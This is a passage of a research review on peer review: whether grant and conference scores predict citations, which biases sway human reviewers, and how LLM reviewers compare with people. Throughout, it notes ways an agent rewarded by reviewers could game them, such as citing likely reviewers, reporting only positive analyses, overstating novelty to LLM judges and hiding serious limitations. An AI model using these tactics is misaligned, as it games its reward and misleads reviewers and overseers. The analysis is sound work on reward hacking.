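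The narrower range of scores probably isn't the main explanation, because citations rose more steeply with better scores in the restricted sample than in Li and Agha's analysis. Fang and colleagues found that each one-point improvement in percentile score went with 9.6 more citations. A ten-point improvement therefore corresponds to 96 citations, about a third of the 291 that the average grant in the full data received.

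The studies differ most in what they measured. Li and Agha estimated how much the average outcome changes with the score, while the AUC and the share of variation measure how well the score predicts a single grant's outcome. Citations vary so much between grants (the standard deviation is 574, twice the mean) that a real difference in averages is hard to see when comparing individual grants. Within the restricted sample, a score better by one standard deviation, or 5.6 points, is associated with about 54 more citations, less than a tenth of the standard deviation in citations. An agency that funds thousands of projects would benefit from following such scores, but they are little help in guessing which of two good projects will do better.

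Fang and colleagues also could not adjust for the year of the award. Citations per paper roughly doubled between 1980 and 2004, while the NIH became more selective, so newer grants tended to have both better scores and more citations. That could have produced some of the small correlation they found. On the other hand, they emphasize that grants with scores between 3 and 20 did not differ significantly from those with neighbouring scores, but a steady trend would often give the same result if the change from one score to the next were small.

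Both teams used only funded grants, and Lindner and Nakamura argue that no such sample can properly test the scores. Of 39,337 applications they examined from 2007 and 2008, the NIH funded 17%. About 15% of the awards went to projects that would not have been funded on their scores alone, and agency staff often negotiated changes after the review, so the funded project differed somewhat from the one reviewers had scored. Li and Agha partly addressed the selection problem by looking only at scores of 15 or better, a range in which the NIH funded almost 93% of applications. The relationship was stronger there, with 2.9% fewer citations for each point the score worsened. But we can't tell from their data what the rejected applications would have achieved.

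A temporary budget increase at the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute came closer to testing whether review scores predict how research turns out. According to *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket* (Wang, 2026), the institute funded 165 grants that had missed its usual cutoff, as well as 458 that had met it. The two groups did not differ significantly in citation impact per dollar, though this doesn't prove that they were equally good.

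### Newer evidence from ICLR and ICML

Conferences allow a better test, because rejected papers are often published anyway. Wang used 10,625 rejected ICLR submissions from 2017 to 2024 to compare ways of choosing a few more papers to accept. Choosing those with the highest average review scores beat a random draw by 10.7 citation percentiles when the extra places equalled 1% of the papers accepted that year, and by 6.6 when they equalled 10%.

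Wang was mainly interested in "golden tickets", which let one enthusiastic reviewer rescue a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject. Papers with one score far above the panel's average did no better than the random draw. This is evidence against the idea that averaging scores discards valuable minority opinions, at least when citations are the measure. But Wang could find citation records for only 70% of the rejected papers, and an average percentile may hide a few spectacular successes. Reviewers with only one ticket might also use it more carefully than they give high scores.

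Some evidence suggests that review scores can identify the top papers. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) ranked 126 ICLR papers by their human reviewers' scores. The top ten included 5 of the 13 most cited papers, when about one would be expected by chance. But the sample is small, and acceptance may have brought the high-scoring papers more citations.

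Su, Collina and colleagues (2025), in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers*, are less encouraging. At the 2023 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), they asked authors with several submissions to rank their own papers, and then counted citations over 16 months. Comparing papers by the same author removes much of the influence of fame and field. The table gives average citations for each author's best and worst papers, by either measure:

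| | Authors' ranking: best | Authors' ranking: worst | Final review score: best | Final review score: worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted papers | 27.4 | 13.8 | 25.6 | 17.6 |
| Rejected papers | 12.4 | 6.4 | 10.0 | 9.2 |

Only the differences by authors' ranking were statistically significant. But among accepted papers, the better-scored ones had 45% more citations, and a single paper narrows that gap a lot. The most-cited paper, with 979 citations, had a lower score than its authors' other submissions. With 280 authors in the comparison, it adds at least 3.5 citations to the low-scoring group's average. So Su and colleagues show fairly convincingly that authors know something reviewers don't, but they don't show that the scores are uninformative. ICML had rejected seven of the 22 papers with more than 150 citations.

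Review scores are worst at predicting disruptiveness, roughly the extent to which later work builds on a paper instead of on its predecessors. *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) found essentially no correlation between this measure and ICLR scores from 2017 to 2025. Accepted and rejected papers had almost the same average disruptiveness, and 10.3% of the rejected papers were in the most disruptive tenth, compared with 9.5% of the accepted ones. Either reviewers can't recognize disruptive work, or the measure, which also comes from citation data, doesn't capture it well.

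### Why citations are a proxy too

A citation means that another author found a paper useful to mention. Su and colleagues defend citation counts as a practical signal in AI, where researchers often can't immediately prove which idea is best and find out by building on each other's work. But citation counts also depend on other things, such as how well known the authors are and how crowded the field is, since a paper in a crowded field has more potential citers than an equally good one in a small field. When Hoepner and colleagues split the ICLR 2023 papers by field, the correlation between citations and review scores grew in some fields and vanished in others.

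Lindner and Nakamura add that authors often choose references to support their own case, so striking positive results get more citations than equally relevant null results. Even papers with more than 1,000 citations sometimes fail to reproduce. In the optimizer example, a paper whose claimed twofold speedup came from a badly tuned baseline could be a standard reference for years.

Citation counts can also be wrong. For 123 of the ICLR papers in *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment*, an earlier data collection recorded 57% as uncited after twelve months, while a later one with the same cutoff recorded 8%.

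Reviewers may not be trying to predict citations, since a careful proof of a minor result can deserve a good score, but even people who do try have little success. NeurIPS reviewers in 2014 also rated whether each paper might have a major impact, and that rating correlated at only 0.16 with the citations of accepted papers. The reviewers' confidence in their own reviews correlated more strongly with citations, at 0.25, perhaps because clearly written papers are both easier to review confidently and more likely to be cited. In a study presented at the Peer Review Congress, editors at *The BMJ* tried to sort manuscripts by future citations, and their agreement with the actual categories, measured by kappa, ranged from 0.02 to 0.27.

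A weak correlation between review scores and citations doesn't show how well scores track quality, because it also depends on how well citations track quality. Suppose both track quality with independent errors. Their correlation with each other is then the product of their correlations with quality. If that product is about 0.3, as the NeurIPS data suggest, scores correlate with quality at 0.6 if citations do at 0.5, but at only 0.33 if citations do at 0.9.

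The errors may not be independent, though. A fashionable topic could please reviewers and draw citations, which would produce a correlation even if neither measured quality. An author's fame could do the same despite anonymous review, because more than a quarter of the ICML 2023 papers in the ranking study were online before the submission deadline. Replication would test more directly whether reviewers can recognize sound research, but none of these studies checked whether the papers' findings held up.

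## Which features other than quality move human reviewers?

Reviewers rate the same paper higher when it has a famous name on it. They also respond to features of the text that reveal little about the quality of the research, such as a positive result or a citation to their own work. Anonymous review removes most of the advantage of a famous name but doesn't stop reviewers from responding to these features, so an agent that writes anonymous papers can exploit only biases triggered by the text.

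### Famous authors

Single-blind reviewers know who wrote a paper, while double-blind reviewers don't. In *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017) randomly divided the reviewers for the 2017 conference on Web Search and Data Mining (WSDM) into a single-blind group and a double-blind group, and assigned each of 500 papers to two reviewers from each group. They estimated how much the authors' identity changed the odds that a single-blind reviewer would recommend acceptance, using the double-blind reviewers' scores to adjust for quality.

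A famous author multiplied a paper's odds of a positive review by 1.63, a top university by 1.58 and a top company by 2.10. If the paper would otherwise have a 25% chance of a positive review, a famous author or a top university raises that chance to about 35%, and a top company raises it to 41%.

These estimates may be too high. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh (2019), in *On Testing for Biases in Peer Review*, point out that the average of two blind reviews is a noisy measure of quality, since the blind reviewers' scores for the same paper correlated at only about 0.38. If papers from top universities are better, a noisy measure captures only part of the difference, and the model attributes the rest to the university's name. In simulations with no bias, this kind of test could still report bias more than half the time. Stelmakh, Shah and Singh claim only that the test can't establish the WSDM bias,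 not that the bias was absent.

A later experiment avoided the problem by using a single paper. Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, had written it with Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, had a finance journal invite more than 3,300 researchers to review it, and varied which author's name appeared on the manuscript. The cleanest comparison covers the 313 reviewers whose invitation had named nobody:

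| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision or accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (Nobel laureate) | 22.6% | 18.6% | 58.8% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 23.6% |
| Inoua (little known) | 65.4% | 24.8% | 9.9% |

The author's name also changed reviewers' answers to narrower questions, such as whether the data supported the conclusions. This is strong evidence that prestige can matter a great deal, but it comes from one paper and an extreme contrast between Smith, who had about 54,000 citations, and Inoua, who had 42. The effect may be much smaller when differences in status are more ordinary, as *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts* suggests.

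Evidence on gender and nationality is less consistent. Tomkins and colleagues found no significant effect of having a female author, although they did find one when they pooled their result with earlier experiments. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field experiment with 530 conference submissions, single-blind reviewers favoured papers with senior co-authors and disfavoured those with Asian first authors. Male first authors received slightly higher ratings even when reviewers couldn't see the names, so seeing the names can't explain the whole gap.

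### How much anonymity removes

Double-blind review often fails to hide who wrote a paper, because many conferences let authors post a preprint (a public draft) before the decision. *Who Pays for Open Review?* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found that 38% of the ICLR 2026 papers that reached a decision were already on a preprint server when reviewing began, and compared them with papers that had no preprint before the decision.

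Ratings rose with the prestige of the authors' institutions in both groups, as they would if prestigious institutions produced better papers. They rose by 0.071 points per step on a ten-step prestige scale where a preprint had revealed the names, and by 0.050 where none had. Over the whole prestige scale, the difference adds up to at most 0.19 points on a rating scale from 0 to 10. It also depends on the measure of a team's prestige, and it was not significant when Zhao and colleagues used only the first author's institution.

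Area chairs' decisions show a similar pattern. Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki (2026), in *Bias at the Borderline*, examined 10,416 ICLR papers from 2019 to 2025 with scores near the acceptance threshold. Among papers with equal scores, those without an author from a top-25 institution were accepted less often than those with one. The gap was 3.4 percentage points when a preprint had identified the authors and 0.2 points when none had.

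Neither study proves that the names caused the difference, because authors choose whether to post a preprint, and the more confident ones may do so more often. Area chairs may also have noticed merits that the scores missed. Ibrahim and colleagues checked whether borderline papers from less prestigious institutions had to be better to be accepted. If so, the accepted ones should later have been cited more, but they received fewer citations than equally scored papers from top institutions. Prestige also attracts citations, however, so this result doesn't rule out bias by the area chairs.

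The effects at ICLR are far smaller than in the Nobel experiment, as one would expect if many reviewers never saw the preprint and most differences in prestige were modest. Posting early probably helps a well-known group a little. An agent with no name to reveal gains nothing from it, though it could try to write like a famous group. Tomkins and colleagues cite software that identified who wrote anonymous papers 40–50% of the time, and 80% for very prolific authors, so papers contain clues to who wrote them. None of these experiments tested whether false clues would raise a score.

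Reviewers seem to lose little information when authors' names are hidden. In the experiment with 530 submissions, single-blind and double-blind ratings predicted eventual publication about equally well. Information Matters' *Does double blind peer review reduce bias* (2022) describes a study in which reviewers disagreed more when they couldn't see the names. Some of the agreement under single-blind review may have come from a shared preference for famous authors, which would make the scores more reliable without making them more valid.

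### Collusion rings

Anonymity does not protect peer review when authors and reviewers cooperate. Michael Littman described how they do so in *Collusion Rings Threaten the Integrity of Computer Science Research* (2021). Members of a ring tell each other the titles of their submissions and hide their conflicts of interest. Reviewers bid on the papers they would like to review, and conferences use these bids to assign papers, so members can often get each other's work and give it high scores.

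Nobody knows how common collusion rings are, because their members have reason to hide them. If a paper has three reviewers, one colluding reviewer controls a third of the average score and can also argue for the paper in the discussion. An agent in training normally can't choose its judges or contact them privately, so it can't collude with them unless its developer gives it a way to.

### Novelty and positive results

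Reviewers should reward novelty, but they may penalize proposals that are too novel. For *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016) organized a real grant competition at a medical research university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals. According to an earlier version, *The Novelty Paradox & Bias for Normal Science* (2012), 142 evaluators judged 150 proposals, for a total of 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs.

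Evaluators rated highly novel proposals lower than moderately novel ones, and proposals with little novelty also did poorly. Christoph Riedl, one of the researchers, attributes the low ratings of highly novel proposals to evaluators misunderstanding ideas from outside their established paradigms (Northeastern University, *Highly novel research proposals being systematically rejected*, 2016).

The random assignment rules out that novel proposals happened to get harsher evaluators. The novel proposals may still have been worse, because novelty itself can't be assigned at random. The evidence from journals is weaker. *Is novel research worth doing?*, an analysis of submissions to 49 journals, found no strong association between novelty and reviewers' recommendations, even though novel manuscripts received more citations in their first year. A cautious author would still present a new idea as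 a moderate extension of something familiar, and an agent could learn to do the same.

The evidence on positive results is cleaner because an experimenter can change the result without changing the rest of the paper. For *Testing for the Presence of Positive-Outcome Bias in Peer Review* (2010), Emerson and colleagues wrote two versions of a fabricated medical study, one that found a difference between the treatments and one that didn't, and sent them to reviewers at two orthopaedic journals. About 97% of reviewers recommended publishing the positive version, compared with 80% for the other.

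Reviewers also gave the positive version higher marks for its methods section, which was identical in both versions, and noticed fewer of the errors that the experimenters had planted. The greater usefulness of a positive finding might justify the first gap, but it wouldn't explain these two differences. For an agent, this is probably the most dangerous of the biases in the text, because the agent could satisfy reviewers by trying many analyses and reporting the one that worked, and the positive result would make reviewers less likely to catch the mistake.

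### Citing the reviewer

Reviewers seem to be kinder to papers that cite them. Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2022), in *Cite-seeing and Reviewing*, studied two conferences, ICML 2020 and the 2021 conference on Economics and Computation (EC). They selected papers that had at least one reviewer whose work the paper cited and at least one whose work it didn't. For two such reviewers of the same paper,

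$$s_{\text{cited}} - s_{\text{uncited}} = \alpha + d + \text{noise}$$

where $s$ is a reviewer's initial score, $d$ is the part of the gap that comes from differences in their expertise, seniority and interest in the paper, and $\alpha$ is the effect of the citation. Both read the same paper, so its quality cancels out.

At EC, a citation was associated with a score 0.23 points higher on a five-point scale (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 0.40). At ICML, the same kind of model estimated a difference of 0.16 points on a six-point scale. Another ICML comparison, which matched reviewers more closely but covered only 60 papers, estimated 0.42 points.

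Nobody added or removed citations at random, so cited reviewers might like the topic more in ways that the adjustments miss. Fair penalties for overlooking a reviewer's relevant work can't explain much of the result, because the researchers checked for such cases at EC and removed the three they found.

The average gain from citing a reviewer is modest. One extra point from one reviewer moves a paper up by about 11% of the ranking, so 0.23 points should move it up by two or three percent. But adding a citation takes almost no effort, and double-blind review doesn't prevent it. Authors don't know who their reviewers will be, but ICML assigns papers partly by comparing their text with reviewers' past papers, so people who have written the most similar work are likely candidates. An agent could cite dozens of them. Many human authors are willing to do something similar. Stelmakh and colleagues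 cite a survey in which more than 40% said they would add unnecessary citations for a journal known to ask for them.

### Long words and irrelevant equations

Papers with longer words in their abstracts used to get slightly better scores, but the advantage seems to have disappeared. *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (Zheng, 2026) analyzed 124,615 human reviews of ICLR papers from 2018 to 2025. It measured complexity by counting syllables in the abstract's long words, excluding technical terms, which depend on the topic. In 2018–2020, papers with abstracts at the 90th percentile of complexity scored 0.075 standard deviations higher than those at the median. In 2023–2025, the difference was 0.002.

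A change like this could come from the papers instead of the reviewers. To separate the two, Zheng used a second set of reviews that one family of language models wrote in early 2025 for papers from all eight years. Their standards could not have changed from the 2018 papers to the 2025 ones, and the models rewarded complexity in both the early period (0.109 standard deviations) and the late one (0.094). So the change probably came from the human reviewers.

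Zheng interprets this to mean that elaborate prose stopped being a useful signal once anyone could generate it easily. But the timing is less clear, because human reviewers' preference for it had already dropped close to zero in 2020 before recovering somewhat. Reviewers still favoured abstracts with more varied sentence lengths, by 0.052 standard deviations. These are all correlations, and varied sentence lengths may just be a sign of a careful author.

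The evidence on mathematics comes from a small experiment. In *The nonsense math effect*, Eriksson (2012) showed 200 people with postgraduate degrees two real abstracts, one from anthropology and one from sociology. One of the two, chosen at random, had an extra sentence at the end containing an equation from an unrelated paper. People rated the abstract with the meaningless equation 4.7 points higher on average, on a scale from 0 to 100.

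The effect depended heavily on the participants' field. It was 6.6 points among people with degrees in the humanities or social sciences and 13.9 among those from other fields such as education. Among the 69 with degrees in mathematics, science or technology, it was −1.3, with a margin of error of about 4.5 points. Machine-learning reviewers resemble this last group, so a random equation probably wouldn't impress them. But most participants had only a master's degree and were doing a five-minute task online, and the equation had nothing to do with the abstract. A plausible but unnecessary theorem might impress busy reviewers more.

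### People who judge reviews are biased too

Having people rate reviews could help correct bad reviewing if the ratings are trustworthy. Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues (2023) tested whether they are at NeurIPS 2022, in *Peer Reviews of Peer Reviews*. They padded ten real reviews with useless text, such as a repeated summary and the paper's abstract, which increased the average length from 268 words to 755. They then randomly gave 458 experienced reviewers and area chairs either the original or the padded version of a review.

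The padded reviews scored 0.56 points higher on a seven-point scale. Among the individual criteria, coverage gained the most, at 0.83 points on a five-point scale, although the padding added nothing new. The experiment shows that even experts can mistake length for thoroughness, but it did not test whether padding a *paper* would raise its scores.

Authors were also biased when they rated the reviews of their own papers. They rated reviews recommending rejection 1.4 points lower than reviews recommending acceptance, after adjustments for length and for other people's ratings of the same reviews. This part of the study was observational, but the gap is large. Training an LLM reviewer on such ratings would push it toward long, favourable reviews.

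## Do language models raise the same points as human reviewers?

In 2023, GPT-4 shared about as many points with a human reviewer as two human reviewers shared with each other. Newer models write much longer reviews and so cover more of the points that people make, but they put less weight on unclear writing and lack of novelty than people do.

### How to measure overlap

The first large comparison came from Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models provide useful feedback on research papers?* They used 3,096 papers from 15 Nature-family journals and 1,709 from ICLR. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, the text of each paper and asked it to outline a review. Then they measured overlap in three steps:

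1. GPT-4 listed the separate criticisms in each review, whether a person or GPT-4 had written it.
2. GPT-4 compared two lists, paired the comments that made the same point, and rated each pair's similarity from 5 to 10. The researchers kept only pairs rated 7 or higher, because people often didn't see the weaker pairs as matches.
3. The researchers calculated what share of the comments in the first list, $A$, had a match in the second, $B$:

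$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A|}$$

When they compared two people, they used only as many of the first person's comments as GPT-4 had made on that paper.

| Papers | GPT-4 and one human reviewer | Two human reviewers | GPT-4's review of another paper and one human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nature-family journals | 30.9% | 28.6% | 0.4% |
| ICLR | 39.2% | 35.3% | 3.9% |

The last column is a control for generic comments. The researchers replaced each GPT-4 review with GPT-4's review of a different paper from the same journal and category, or from the same year of ICLR. If GPT-4's comments had suited any paper, the swap would have made little difference.

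People checked the automatic matching on 12,035 pairs of comments. They agreed with 78% of the matches it had made, and it had found 88% of the matches they identified. For the journal version, *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?* (2024), four people compared the comments themselves on 400 papers. They found a hit rate of 28% for GPT-4 and 25% for a second human reviewer, so the result doesn't depend on GPT-4 judging its own comments.

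Liang and colleagues also surveyed 308 researchers who had received a GPT-4 review of their own paper. Of these, 57.4% found the review helpful or very helpful, and 82.4% found it more helpful than feedback from at least some human reviewers. About half of the latter group chose the answer "less helpful than many, but more helpful than some". The participants were volunteers, so they may already have liked the idea of GPT-4 reviews.

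These results are now mainly of historical interest. GPT-4 saw no figures and only the first 6,500 tokens (words or parts of words) of each paper, about half the length of the average Nature-family paper. Researchers still measure overlap in much the same way.

### How the same reviewers can overlap a lot or a little

The result depends on how long the reviews are, how generic their comments are, and how strictly someone matches them. Suppose a paper claims that a new optimizer is twice as fast as AdamW, as in the earlier example, and a human reviewer makes five comments:

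1. The authors copied AdamW's learning rate from an older recipe instead of tuning it.
2. The largest model has only 0.1 billion parameters.
3. The method is almost identical to an existing optimizer.
4. Each result comes from a single run.
5. The derivation is hard to follow.

An LLM reviewer makes four:

- AdamW might do better with a tuned learning rate.
- The experiments should include image models.
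- The paper doesn't report memory use.
- The paper doesn't discuss its broader implications.

The comment on AdamW clearly matches the human reviewer's first comment. The comment on image models matches the human's second only loosely, since both are requests for wider experiments but not the same ones.

Now suppose the LLM reviewer adds eight more comments, two of which match the human's points about model size and single runs. Or suppose it instead writes a generic review asking for stronger baselines, more experiments, clearer writing and more discussion of earlier work.

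| LLM review | Matching | Share of the LLM's comments that match | Share of the human's comments that match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four specific comments | Strict | 1/4 = 25% | 1/5 = 20% |
| Four specific comments | Loose | 2/4 = 50% | 2/5 = 40% |
| Twelve specific comments | Strict | 3/12 = 25% | 3/5 = 60% |
| Four generic comments | Strict | 0% | 0% |
| Four generic comments | Loose | 4/4 = 100% | 5/5 = 100% |

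The longer review covers three times as many of the human's points, although its comments are, on average, no more likely to match one. The generic review gets a perfect result under loose matching, even though a model could write it without reading the paper.

One way to correct for length is to draw five of the model's twelve comments at random, to match the human's five. On average, these five would cover 3 × 5/12 = 1.25 of the human's points, or 25%.

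### Newer measurements

Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities*, made this correction for reviews by GPT-5 and two open models. They used 50 ICLR 2026 submissions and 31 *Nature Communications* papers, in the versions the human reviewers had seen. They measured each model review's coverage, the share of all weaknesses listed by the paper's human reviewers that it also contains. For comparison, they measured how well each human review covered the weaknesses listed in the others.

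GPT-5 covered 52% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised at ICLR and 33% at *Nature Communications*, while a human reviewer covered 27% and 14%, respectively. But GPT-5's ICLR reviews averaged 3,447 words while human reviews averaged 454, and GPT-5 raised a median of 36 concerns per review, compared with 11 for people. Correcting for length brought GPT-5's coverage roughly level with a human reviewer's.

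The correction draws comments at random, so it is somewhat unfair to a reviewer who puts the most important points first. But without it, a model gets credit for every match and is not penalized for the many comments that match no human point, even though someone would have to check them.

The strictness of the matching made a large difference here too. With the same lists of comments, average coverage was 37% when a language model that had access to the paper matched them, and 13% when a simpler program looked for shared words. A third method, which compared numerical representations of meaning, gave 36% but often paired different comments than the language model did. The average is therefore more trustworthy than any claim about which particular points the reviewers share.

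Some models also still make generic comments. Fichtl and colleagues searched the ICLR reviews for stock complaints, such as a request for a more comprehensive analysis. The most frequent one appeared in 37 of 50 reviews by Llama 4 Scout, an open model. Each stock complaint appeared in at most 8 of GPT-5's 50 reviews and at most 14 of the 192 human reviews.

However, language models may have written some of the reviews treated as human. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (Ghosh, Saim and Jiang, 2026) cites an analysis that flagged about a fifth of ICLR 2026 reviews as fully AI-generated. If that is right, some of GPT-5's matches at ICLR were with reviews written by other language models, which probably raised its coverage.

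### Which points differ

**Clarity and reproducibility.** *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) sorted by topic the criticisms that human reviewers and 12 models made of 898 NeurIPS and ICLR papers. Clarity made up a smaller share of the criticisms from nearly all the models than of those from people, by 20.4 percentage points for GPT-5-mini and 15.0 for GPT-5.4. Reproducibility made up a larger share for several models than for people, by up to 13.1 points for GPT-4.1-mini. The prompt told every model to consider clarity, so a missing instruction can't explain the clarity gap.

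Because these are shares, a model that writes many comments could still make as many about clarity as a person does. The comparison may also be distorted because OpenReview usually displays the final versions of accepted papers, in which authors may already have fixed the passages that reviewers found unclear. But Fichtl and colleagues used the original submissions and found a similar difference. Of the specific changes that human reviewers recommended, 16% were revisions to the text, compared with 5% for GPT-5. New experiments or analyses made up 61% of GPT-5's recommendations and 36% of the human reviewers'. Perhaps language models comment less on clarity because they have less trouble than people with dense prose.

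In *Automatically Evaluating the Paper Reviewing Capability of Large Language Models*, Shin, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared eight models' reviews of rejected ICLR papers with expert reviews. They labelled each point by its target, such as the method or the experiments, and by the quality it concerned, such as novelty or validity. They measured agreement on these labels with the F1 score, which penalizes both missed and extra labels and equals 1 when the labels match exactly.

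For novelty as a strength, three models reported in detail all scored 0.66. For novelty as a weakness, they scored between 0.01 and 0.12, because models often praised a paper's novelty but rarely criticized the lack of it. All three scored 0.95 for validity as a weakness, but this label is easy to agree on. Two reviews match if each questions the validity of anything at all, and nearly every review probably does.

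Liang and colleagues found that GPT-4 commented on novelty about a tenth as often as people did. One likely reason is that a model without a search tool can't easily check whether someone has published the idea before. GPT-4 is old now, but newer studies show signs of a similar difference. In *Guiding LLM Peer Reviewers* (2026), people more often marked research down for limited practical impact or international significance, while the models concentrated on rigour, generalizability and the scale of the evidence. Ghosh and colleagues found that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models almost never criticized a paper's opening pages, where authors explain why the problem matters.

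Human reviewers don't always focus on broader issues, though. According to *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026), human reviews were especially likely to criticize a missing analysis of computing costs, while LLM reviews more often criticized weak comparisons with baselines. Still, if a judge rarely objects to a lack of novelty, an agent rewarded by that judge risks little by exaggerating how new its work is.

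**The appendix.** Ghosh and colleagues asked four recent models to review 200 submissions to ICLR 2027. On average, 62% of the weaknesses the models listed drew at least partly on the appendix, compared with 8.4% in human reviews from ICLR 2021–2024. Only 14% relied on the appendix alone, and many of the others came from comparing it with the main text. Fewer than 30% of the weaknesses listed by GPT-5, an older model, involved the appendix. All the papers had long appendices, so the difference is probably smaller for a typical paper.

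Ghosh and colleagues worry that such comments distract from a paper's main idea, but they didn't measure whether the comments were correct or useful. Some of the comments may be important, because a flaw that undermines the whole paper, such as a badly tuned baseline, may be visible only in the appendix.

*Are We There Yet?* (2024) found that LLM reviews were 4.5 times more consistent with the limitations disclosed in papers than human reviews were. A review that repeats a disclosed limitation gives the editor little new information, even when the limitation is real. Authors could also influence such a review by disclosing a few harmless limitations and leaving out the serious ones.

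### What overlap can establish

High overlap shows that a model's comments resemble human reviewers' comments, and the swapped-paper control shows that they concern the right paper. But people and models may both be making the same comments out of habit. Suppose 40% of human reviewers ask for another ablation (an experiment that removes one part of a method to see whether it matters), regardless of the paper. A model that always asks for one will then match 40% of reviewers on that comment, which is about the same as GPT-4's overall hit rate at ICLR.

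The swapped-paper control detects such a habit only if the model words its comments in general terms. A request to test the optimizer without its momentum term wouldn't match the reviews of a paper on image recognition, even if the model makes an equivalent request about every paper.

GPT-4 raised 15% of the points made by only one ICLR reviewer and 39% of those made by three or more. Liang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that GPT-4 notices major problems, but the same pattern would appear if GPT-4 were repeating habitual complaints, because many reviewers make them too.

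There is better evidence that overlap partly reflects real flaws. GPT-4's hit rate was 47% for rejected ICLR papers and 31% for papers chosen for talks, which presumably had fewer obvious problems. In *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026), different AI models mostly flagged different paragraphs of ordinary papers, but they overlapped about three times as much on papers with deliberately inserted errors.

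A model's points can be valid even when few of them match those of human reviewers. *PRISM* (2026) gives the example of a paper in which four human reviewers together found 14 valid flaws and an LLM reviewer also found 14, with almost none in common. Half of the human reviewers' points were about experimental design, while five of the model's were about the method's limitations and where it would apply.

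Even a perfect reviewer could have a low hit rate. If a paper has 20 flaws and each human reviewer notices five, a model that lists all 20 and nothing else will match any one person on only 25% of its comments. Training a reviewer to maximize its hit rate would therefore teach it to predict the usual complaints and leave out correct points that people tend to miss. *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by testing whether reviewers find contradictions inserted into papers.

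Human reviews are also becoming a less independent standard of comparison. Ghosh and colleagues found that the share of human criticisms involving the appendix rose from 6% in reviews written in 2024 to 11% in 2025 and 28% in 2026, after the release of models that focus on appendices. The timing doesn't prove that reviewers copied from these models, but if they did, the overlap between human and model reviews will keep rising even if the models get no better at reviewing.

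## Do language models' scores agree with human scores and with each other?

The better language models' scores for a paper agree with a human reviewer's score about as well as a second human's score does. Language models' scores agree with each other more than with human scores, partly because the models make the same mistakes. However, some models give much higher scores than others.

### Why a correlation needs a human baseline

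Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, had GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 review 60 random submissions to ICLR 2026. They then compared the scores with each other and with those of the conference's official reviewers:

| Two scores for the same paper | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Two official reviewers (60 papers) | 0.14 |
| Two official reviewers (all ICLR 2026 papers) | 0.18 |
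| Either model and an official reviewer | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.1 and an official reviewer | 0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and an official reviewer | 0.12 |
| GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.49 |

A correlation of 0.15 between models and people looks like a failure until one sees that the official reviewers did no better with each other. Random error in the human scores limits how high any such correlation can go. Let $h$ be the correlation between one person's score and the opinion that reviewers share, and $m$ the same correlation for a model. If they have nothing else in common, then

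$$r_{\text{human, human}} = h^2 \qquad\text{and}\qquad r_{\text{model, human}} = m\,h$$

With $h^2 = 0.18$, $h$ is 0.42, so a model that matched the shared opinion perfectly ($m = 1$) would correlate at only 0.42 with a single reviewer. GPT-5.1's correlation of 0.26 implies $m = 0.61$, which is above a single reviewer's 0.42, and Claude's 0.12 implies $m = 0.28$, which is below it.

The same judge's scores also correlate more strongly with the average of several reviewers' scores than with a single reviewer's. By this formula, GPT-5.1 would correlate at 0.39 with the average of three reviewers, so correlations from studies that use different comparisons can't be ranked against each other. The correlation also depends on the mix of papers. For one AI reviewing system, Teo and colleagues found correlations with human scores between 0.33 and 0.54, depending on the venue. When they looked at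 accepted and rejected papers separately, the correlations ranged from zero to 0.56.

Sixty papers are too few to settle whether models match people. *Review Arcade* (Hatzel, Steindl and Strich, 2026) used 984 submissions to ACL Rolling Review, where two human scores correlated at 0.31. GPT-5.4's scores correlated with human scores at 0.28, but only with the best of five prompts and when compared with whichever human score was closest. Its average over all five prompts was 0.18. *Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that individual models' scores agreed with human scores as well as other people's did, across 1,404 submissions to six machine-learning conferences. This is probably the best current evidence, because it covers more venues and newer models.

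### Which scores predict decisions?

Baumann and colleagues also studied the reviews that ICLR 2026 actually received. A commercial detector had labelled 15,899 of the 75,800 reviews, or 21%, as fully AI-generated. The label is imperfect but seems reasonable: of 58 reviews that authors publicly accused of being machine-written, the detector had flagged 50. (The "official reviewers" in the table above probably include these reviews, since the number of pairs in the conference-wide figure is about what all 75,800 would form.)

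For 8,015 papers with at least one human review and one AI review, the average human score predicted acceptance with an AUC of 0.822, compared with 0.710 for the average AI score (chance is 0.5).

This comparison favours the human scores, partly because area chairs used them to make the decisions being predicted. The AI-generated reviews were also official and had some influence, but most papers had more human reviews than AI ones, so the human average had more influence and less random error. Among the 1,850 papers with at least two reviews of each kind, the gap shrank by more than half, to 0.798 for human scores against 0.751 for AI scores. Area chairs may also have discounted reviews that looked machine-written, which would lower the AI figure however accurate those reviews were.

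### Generous and strict models

Two judges can rank papers in the same order even if one scores every paper three points higher. *Interpreting LLM Scores in Peer Review* (2026) therefore treats it as three separate claims, each needing its own evidence, that judges give similar scores on average, that they give each paper a similar score, and that they rank papers in a similar order.

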